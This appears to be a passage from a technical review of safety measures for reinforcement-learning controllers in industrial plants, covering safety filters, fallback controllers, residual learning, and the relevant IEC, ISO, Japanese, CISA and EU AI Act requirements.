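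The policy raised output when forecast demand was higher and lowered it when pressure was high. It brought in extra compressors one at a time as demand grew. Pressure influenced it most, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. For comparison, Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training. The most important input was one compressor's own output level, ahead of pressure, so SHAP did help reveal that this policy had not yet learned the task.

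These methods may not catch a dangerous policy. The rankings of inputs use absolute values, so a policy that raised output at high pressure would get the same ranking as one that lowered output, although the plotted commands would reveal the mistake. The SHAP values also explain only the sum of the commands to all three compressors, so they would miss a policy that kept shifting load between two of them without changing the sum.

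Rare faults are the hardest to find. If a policy misbehaves in 1% of states, a random sample of 120 states, the number used in the SHAP test, has a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of including none of them. If the sample does include one, averaging it with the other 119 will hide the fault. Bezold and colleagues want more research on rare situations before anyone uses such policies where safety is critical.

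Inspecting a learned controller is more useful when engineers write down the right answer beforehand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller that used a neural network to predict the energy use of each possible action. The training data was recorded under fixed rules that rarely varied the actions, so the network learned to predict energy use from the state of the building without using the actions. Its prediction error was low, but it was useless for choosing between actions.

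The team discovered this by testing the network's responses against a few dozen relationships already known from engineering and past data, such as the waste from running too many chillers at low load. To fix the fault, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and trained only on data from the learned controller, although the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for putting a new network into service.

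### Limits on the size and rate of moves

The plant's control system can restrict each command in two steps:

1. Limit the change: keep the new command within Δ of the previous one.
2. Limit the position: keep the result between a fixed minimum and maximum.

Suppose an air damper is 60% open, can move at most 2 percentage points a minute and must stay between 40% and 70%. If the policy suddenly outputs 0%, the damper takes ten minutes to reach 40% and stops there. Operators have that time to notice, and the air supply never stops completely.

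These limits need neither a process model nor a temperature reading, so they hold even when a thermometer is faulty. But they restrict only the damper, which doesn't guarantee that the fire is safe. A 40% opening may be safe with wet waste but far too small with dry waste. Several variables can also each be within range while their combination is dangerous.

The limits should also run on a different computer from the policy, so that one software fault cannot disable both. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes such an arrangement at Google. The cloud software checked each action against the operators' list of constraints, and the data centre's local control system then checked it against its own constraints.

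### A policy that only corrects a PID controller

In residual reinforcement learning, the command is the sum of two parts:

u = u_PID + u_policy

*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of vehicle control units, explains that the conventional controller provides most of the control signal and the learner fine-tunes it. Exploration during training therefore stays close to the behavior of a controller that engineers already trust. However, a large enough correction could cancel the PID output, so the correction needs a cap c that keeps it between −c and c.

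If the PID loop is stable and roughly linear, engineers can then calculate the worst that any policy could do:

largest effect on the measurement = c·Σ|h(k)|

where h(k) is the change in the measurement k steps after a brief correction of one unit. Suppose a test on a furnace gives changes of 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.4 degrees. Their absolute values add up to 4, so a policy with a cap of 3 units can push the temperature at most 12 degrees away from where the PID controller alone would have kept it. The calculation requires no knowledge of the policy.

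The six changes themselves add up to zero because the PID controller's accumulated error eventually cancels any constant correction. The policy can therefore help the furnace recover from a disturbance, but it can't permanently move the furnace to a different temperature. Like a policy that only tunes PID constants, it leaves the compromise between goals to whoever chooses the setpoints. If deposits or a new fuel change the furnace's response, the engineers have to repeat the test because the 12-degree figure no longer applies.

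A related design lets the network adjust the PID constants. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* reports that its version tracked setpoints better than a fixed PID controller and an ordinary learned policy, particularly in operating regions outside the training data. The design has no comparable bound, though, because badly chosen constants can make a loop unstable.

### A policy built on model predictive control

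The policy can also be a model predictive controller whose parameters the learner adjusts between runs to improve the results. Engineers can read the controller's planned moves and limits, which they can't do with an ordinary policy network.

Esfahani and Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, tuned such a policy with multiobjective Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, including how uncertain it is about untried parameters, and uses it to pick the parameters to try next. The four objectives were:

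- the cost of running the process
- the size of the policy gradient, which is zero at an optimum
- any rise in the critic's values from one run to the next
- any rise in the MPC's predicted cost during a run, which is a sign of instability

As with Liu and colleagues' smelting policy, "multiobjective" here refers to the learning method, not to competing goals of the plant. The first objective includes a weighted sum of the reactor's goals.

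Esfahani and Velni tested the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor with a reaction that gives off heat. The policy set the outflow and the coolant flow to control the volume of liquid and the concentration of the raw material. They deliberately gave the MPC a model with five factors wrong by 10 to 20%. Learning ran for 600 episodes of three minutes each, or 30 hours of reactor time. The method quickly performed nearly as well as an MPC with a perfect model. Reinforcement learning without the Bayesian optimisation needed about 350 episodes (17.5 hours) and ended up less accurate.

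The study supports the claim that learning can compensate for a wrong model, but its evidence on safety is weaker. The flow limits were strict, but the limits on volume, concentration and temperature were soft, so the MPC could plan to exceed them at a very high penalty. Designers often use soft limits because a disturbance can otherwise leave the optimiser with no solution. The temperature target was 433 K and the limit 480 K, so the test did not show how the controller behaves close to the limit. The theory also assumes that the model's error has a known type of bound, and the learner pursues stability as an objective without guaranteeing it.

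In the general form of the method, the learner can change even the limits in the optimisation problem. In a plant, those limits should stay fixed.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) uses MPC only as a starting point. It solves the MPC problem in advance, copies the solution into the actor network and then trains as usual. The simulated reactor, based on a real accident, had to stay below 480 K because a second reaction becomes significant at that temperature. Two training trials with DDPG exceeded the limit, one of them nine times, while the policy that started from MPC never did. However, the design does not stop later training from moving the policy away from its safe starting point.

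### A safety filter

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant and changes a command only if it would lead to a violation. Unlike training methods that limit violations on average, it checks every command. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter solves this problem at each step:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖

subject to

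- x₀ = the measured state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), the process model
- every xᵢ and uᵢ within its limits
- x_N in a safe end region

Here u₀ to u_N₋₁ are the next N commands and x₁ to x_N the states they lead to. In the end region, a simple controller can keep the process safe indefinitely. One step of the filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter searches for a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal.
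3. It applies that first command. If the proposal was safe, the two are identical.
4. It stores the rest of the plan as a backup. If it finds no safe plan at the next step, it follows the backup and then hands over to the simple controller.

Take an invented reactor with a limit of 480 K. Each minute the reaction heats it by 6 K, and every percentage point of coolant valve opening cools it by 0.1 K:

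next temperature = temperature + 6 − 0.1·valve

The valve can move at most 20 percentage points a minute. The reactor is now at 475 K with the valve 20% open, and the policy proposes leaving the valve alone. The temperature after one minute would be 479 K, so a filter that checked only one step ahead would allow this action. The table shows what happens if the valve then opens as fast as it can.

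| Minute | Valve, proposal allowed | Temperature | Valve, with filter | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 479 K | 25% | 478.5 K |
| 2 | 40% | 481 K | 45% | 480 K |
| 3 | 60% | 481 K | 65% | 479.5 K |

Once the policy's proposed action is applied, no later action can prevent the violation. A valve opening of 25% is the smallest change to the proposal that avoids it. The safe end region is any temperature up to 480 K with the valve at least 60% open, because the temperature then stops rising even if the valve stays where it is.

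If deposits have reduced the cooling effect from 0.1 to 0.08 K per point, the same valve positions give 479, 481.4 and 482.2 K. The reactor then exceeds its limit even though the filter worked as designed. A filter that allowed for a 20% loss of cooling would have opened the valve to just over 34% in the first minute, enough to keep the reactor within its limit.

A faulty thermometer is worse. If it reads 5 K too low, the reactor is actually at 480 K when the filter starts from 475 K. With the valve at 25%, the reading rises to 478.5 K, as predicted, while the reactor reaches 483.5 K. Comparing predictions with readings would not reveal the fault, but an interlock with its own thermometer could still act.

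Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method uses a model with stated uncertainty. It keeps a margin from the limits that grows along the plan, and it guarantees safety with a chosen probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and leads the process back to where the filter works again, though the process may be outside its limits in the meantime.

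The filter also affects learning. In the example, it changes proposals of 0, 10 and 20% to 25%, so they all earn the same reward and the learner can't tell which was closest to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to penalize the learner in proportion to the filter's correction. They found that aliasing does more harm when designers build the filter into the policy network than when they treat it as part of the plant, although suitable penalties can compensate for this.

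### Switching to a conventional controller

A filter changes individual commands, whereas a fallback takes over from the learned controller completely. A fallback can protect against any policy, including one that has stopped sending commands, as long as the switch happens in time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an exact condition: a policy is safe in a given state if every action it might take leads to a state where the safety controller still has a safe action.

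In the reactor example, suppose the conventional controller opens the valve by 20 percentage points a minute. If the valve is 20% open, the controller can prevent a violation as long as it takes over by 478 K. If the valve is closed, it must take over by 474 K. Switching at a fixed 479 K would be too late in both cases. Switching at a fixed 474 K would often replace the policy unnecessarily, such as when the valve is already 60% open and the reactor could stay at 479 K.

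Handing control from the policy to the PI controller can disturb the process. If the PI controller starts with an old accumulated error, its first command may move the valve suddenly. Engineers avoid this by setting the accumulated error so that the first command equals the current valve position. They also need a minimum time before the policy can take control again, since rapid switching between controllers can destabilise a process, just as switching between PI gains can.

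Google's system in 2018 combined several of these measures. Gamble and Gao list automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation, a smooth transfer during failover, conventional rules as a backup, and an operator override at any time. Failover that happens only after a violation suits a server room, where an hour of slightly high temperatures does little damage, but it would not suit the reactor.

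*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that is known to reach a goal, such as a target temperature range, and preserves that guarantee for the combination. A guarantee of eventually reaching the goal is weaker than a guarantee of staying within limits on the way there. It also depends on the fallback controller being as good as its designers believe. If nobody has retuned the fallback since the last change of feedstock, it may also perform badly when it takes over from the learned policy.

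### Removing the policy before operation

The most cautious option is to learn in simulation and leave the policy there. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and their colleagues at Liveline Technologies tried this on the Industrial Benchmark. The controller's three actions are called velocity, gain and shift. Velocity drives the output from 50 to its target of 70, while gain mainly affects energy consumption and shift mainly affects wear. The ordinary PI controller adjusted only velocity and left gain and shift at 0, the middle of their range from −1 to 1.

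Of the team's 50 TD3 policies, the successful ones held gain at −1 and shift at +1. The team then fixed these two values, retuned the PI controller by trying 100 combinations of its constants, and ran it without any policy.

| Controller | Total reward over 200 steps |
| --- | --- |
| PI controller, gain and shift at 0 | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 policy | −204.92 |
| Retuned PI controller with the learned gain and shift | −203.46 |

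The combination cut total cost by 30% compared with the ordinary PI controller and matched the best learned policy. It also avoided the failed training runs, because engineers only had to copy two numbers from a successful run.

Reinforcement learning was probably unnecessary for finding the two constants. Both lie at the ends of their range, so trying −1, 0 and 1 for each would have included the best pair. Testing all nine pairs with 100 PI tunings each would take 900 runs of 200 steps, or 180,000 simulated steps, compared with 1.75 million for training the 50 TD3 policies. But the study tested only one target, and two constants could not replace an adaptive policy on a plant where the best gain depends on the load or the raw material.

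### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

A common objection to all these safeguards is that tight limits exclude the unusual moves that make a policy useful. Gamble and Gao deliberately kept Google's cooling system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and acknowledged that this reduced the savings. Even so, the reported improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, which they attribute to more training data. This comparison was not controlled, but it is evidence against the claim that limits remove most of the benefit.

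The commercial cooling study gives better evidence. Its controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flows. For three months at each of two sites, the controller alternated daily with the existing rules, and the team compared hours with similar weather and load. Even within these limits, the controller saved 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other compared with the existing rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand.

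The limits sometimes conflicted, leaving the learned controller no permitted action, and they occasionally ruled out actions that the old rule-based controller took. The team and the building managers then relaxed some of the limits, but the study doesn't report how much this increased savings. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had less freedom.

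On the Industrial Benchmark, even removing the policy did not worsen performance, but only because the best strategy there was to hold two settings constant. Esfahani and Velni's policy matched a model predictive controller that had a perfect model, but this result does not show whether a less restricted policy would have done better.

The compressed-air study fits the objection best, because its saving came directly from giving up a margin. By a common rule of thumb, lowering the pressure by 1 bar saves about 7% of a compressor's electricity, so 4% corresponds to a little under 0.6 bar. If the factory allowed the policy to go only 0.3 bar below the old average, about half the saving would disappear. (The factory could also try lowering the setpoint of its existing controller by the same amount, which might save much of the energy without any learning.)

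Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance below that of the best policy that never breaks a limit. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would make a future violation unavoidable. In their simulated tests, the filtered learners had no violations during training and did at least as well as unfiltered ones. However, the proof requires a process that does not change over time and a filter that identifies exactly which states are safe, and a plant with ageing equipment and varying raw materials meets neither condition.

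With an exact model of the reactor, the filter had to open the valve only 5 points more than the policy chose. Allowing for a 20% loss of cooling raised this to 14 points, so most of the restriction came from uncertainty about the cooling. The plant could reduce that uncertainty by cleaning the heat exchanger or measuring its performance more often. Engineers can use the filter's log to find operating points where it repeatedly overrides the policy and where better measurements would therefore help.

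## What safety standards and laws require

Engineers can decide whether to put a filter or a fallback controller around a learned policy, but international standards specify how reliable the interlocks behind it must be. Rules for AI itself are newer and mostly voluntary. The main binding law, the European Union's AI Act, puts its strictest requirements on AI with a safety role and exempts most systems that only optimise.

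### Ordinary control and certified safety functions

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical and programmable systems that perform safety functions. IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which includes the distributed control system (DCS) and its PID loops, from the safety instrumented system, which consists of the interlocks' own sensors, logic and valves. It requires the two to be independent enough that a failure of the control system cannot disable the safety system.

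Engineers estimate how much each safety function must reduce the risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL). The first measure in the table applies to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, and the second to functions it needs more often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
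| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail and also determines how rigorously engineers must specify, review and test its software. That work is easy for a rule such as "close the fuel valve at 480 K" and very hard for a policy with a hundred inputs. IEC 61508 lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

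Designers therefore normally keep a learned controller on the ordinary side, where it needs no SIL. Under IEC 61511, they may not assume that ordinary control has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. Demonstrating even that rate from operating experience alone, at 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure. The Yokkaichi controller has run for just over four years.

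### How an uncertified controller affects safety

A controller outside the safety system can still make accidents more likely by causing the interlock to act more often. If the two fail independently, then

accidents per year = demands on the interlock per year × probability that it fails when needed

Suppose a furnace's interlock develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it once a year. A fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the probability that the interlock fails when needed is about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is within the SIL 2 range. With the old controller, the furnace reached the interlock's limit once in ten years, which gives one accident in about 2,300 years. A learned policy saves fuel by running closer to the limit and reaches it once a year. With the same interlock, the plant can now expect an accident about every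 230 years.

If the plant's target is one accident in 1,000 years, the plant no longer meets it. To meet it, the plant could test the interlock every 12 weeks, install a better one or make the policy keep a larger margin. The calculation underestimates the accident rate if the policy and the interlock share a thermometer, because one false reading can both cause the overheating and prevent the shutdown.

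IEC 61511 requires operators to compare the actual number of demands with the number they assumed. Two demands in the first year would be a strong warning, since the chance of that is only about 0.5% at the old rate. A year with no demands would prove little, because the chance of that is 37% even at the new rate. Counting how often the furnace comes within a few degrees of the limit gives an earlier indication.

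### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function
- AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions protect it
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

The controllers at Yokkaichi and in the data centre belong to the second group. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that can indirectly affect a safety function from AI that is isolated enough that it cannot. The fuel-saving policy in the example is the first kind, even though it is not connected to the interlock.

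TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but contains no requirements that a plant could be certified against. India has adopted it unchanged as a national standard, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Part 1 of the report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*). Part 2 gives guidance on the same three uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples.

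The series was still in development in 2026. The latest recorded stage of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is a committee draft, and voting on it closed on 11 April. Committee drafts often change before publication, so designing a learned safety function around one is a risk for manufacturers.

### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan has AI guidance written specifically for plants. Three government bodies responsible for industry, fire safety and labour issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) to help plants adopt AI, because equipment was ageing and safety staff were scarce.

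The method covers three kinds of quality. Engineers first state what the whole system must achieve in use, then what the AI component must achieve to support that, and finally what requirements the data and the model must meet as a result. The five use cases include optimising a plant's operation.

One worked example from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency uses a model to estimate the remaining thickness of a pipe's wall. Maintenance engineers use the estimate and other sensor data to decide whether to measure the pipe. If the estimate is too low, the plant pays for an unnecessary inspection, but if it is too high, a corroded pipe may stay in service. An average error would not distinguish between these two cases, so the engineers need separate targets for safety and for cost.

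The second edition also clarified how this assessment fits with established hazard studies, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a team asks what would happen if each flow or temperature in the plant were too high or too low. The team can also ask what would happen if a learned controller sent the wrong command to each valve, without having to know why it would.

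The guidelines rely heavily on the developer's own account. Under a proposal by NITE (2022), Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, applicants whose technology had no field results yet would check themselves against the guidelines' record form. For systems with field data, reviewers would look at the rate of wrong judgements and ask how developers had replaced missing examples of rare events. In principle, reviewers would not assess commercial AI software and would leave its performance to the maker.

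### The operational technology principles

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) first advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job. If they still choose AI, the main recommendations for a learned controller are:

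- Test it away from production first, and later with real control hardware.
- Limit active control without a human in the loop.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control.
- Add the AI's possible failures to the plant's safety and incident procedures.
- Log its inputs and outputs under an identity of its own.
- Agree with the vendor that the operator can switch AI features off.

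The second recommendation works well in advisory mode but poorly in closed loop, where nobody could approve dozens of settings every few minutes. CISA also suggests using thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger human intervention, which is more realistic for a fast controller. It warns that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice.

The guidance also favors designs in which data can leave the control network but nothing outside has permanent access to it. A cloud service that only gives advice can work this way, but one that sends commands to valves needs a route into the network. A closed-loop policy is therefore better placed on a controller inside the plant, like Yokogawa's.

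CISA acknowledges that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that plants need. It is also unsure whether explanation tools are good enough for this setting. Its firmest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

### When the EU AI Act treats a controller as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These duties include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components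 in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

A plant's legal obligations depend largely on the term "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, redefined it as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that endangers them if it fails. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is exempt, unless its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

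The amended text does not specify whether to judge the failure with or without the plant's interlocks. Almost any policy that controls fuel and air could endanger people if the interlocks are ignored, so the exemption for optimisation would rarely apply to furnaces, but almost none could if the interlocks are taken into account.

The Commission's draft examples, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, suggest that interlocks count against classifying a system as high-risk. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk where existing safety systems keep working independently, and neither is a demand forecast for the electricity grid where other systems handle safety. However, neither tool controls equipment directly. In the road examples, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only provides information about traffic flow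 is not. The classification of a closed-loop combustion policy is therefore less certain than that of an advisory one. The draft predates the July amendment, and consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

For infrastructure, the draft adds the condition that a national authority must have designated the operator as a critical entity, meaning one that provides an essential service. The table applies these rules to typical cases.

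| Controller | Likely result | High-risk duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steelworks: policy that sets oxygen or fuel for cost and quality, with independent interlocks | Not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Incinerator or power plant: policy that optimises combustion, with independent interlocks | Probably not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Designated heat or electricity supplier: AI that detects a dangerous furnace pressure and cuts the fuel | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
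| Boiler sold with AI overpressure protection that needs third-party assessment | High-risk as a product's safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine in a steelworks: AI that stops it to protect workers | Covered through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Making steel and burning waste are not on the Annex III list. An incinerator can still come under it by supplying heat or electricity.

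A safety component can still be high-risk if it only advises operators. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude from this exemption any system that produces a specific recommendation. An AI that told operators when to cut the fuel to prevent an explosion would therefore remain high-risk.

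The July amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. According to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP says manufacturers should in principle be spared a second assessment. The trade union federation industriAll Europe opposed the change as a threat to workers' safety. The amendment requires a consistent level of protection, but whether workers get it depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

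### China

China has adopted IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as national standards, GB/T 20438 and GB/T 21109, so the separation of control and protection is familiar there too. Its best-known AI regulations, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, concern services for the public. It is unclear whether China has a binding national rule specifically for AI in industrial control. Beijing's record-keeping rule for automatic optimisation in incinerators is part of an emission standard and does not cover the controller's safety.

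### Retraining and unfamiliar conditions

A certificate or a successful trial applies to the version that engineers tested. If a plant retrains its policy every three months, as DeepThermal's design allows, no version runs for more than about 2,200 hours, far fewer than the 300,000 in the earlier calculation. Experience with earlier versions helps only if the operator can show that the new one behaves similarly in the conditions that matter for safety.

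Under the European Union's amended rules, high-risk systems already in use before the dates in the table are exempt from the new duties unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those at some municipal incinerators, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendment does not specify whether new network weights are a significant change of design. Under the original Act, the provider of a system that keeps learning can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and changes within that plan need no new assessment. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then normally share documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing.

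No standard or law described here sets a minimum performance for a policy outside its training data. CISA asks operators to keep validating their models and to watch for drift, but lets them choose the tests and thresholds. A random sample of old records is a poor test because it contains the same fuels and seasons as the training data. Engineers learn more by leaving out a whole winter or one type of waste, training on the rest and testing on what they left out. If the policy fails, they can restrict it to the conditions it has handled and use conventional control in other conditions. Testing the policy on conditions missing from the records, such as a new fuel, still requires a simulator or a supervised trial.
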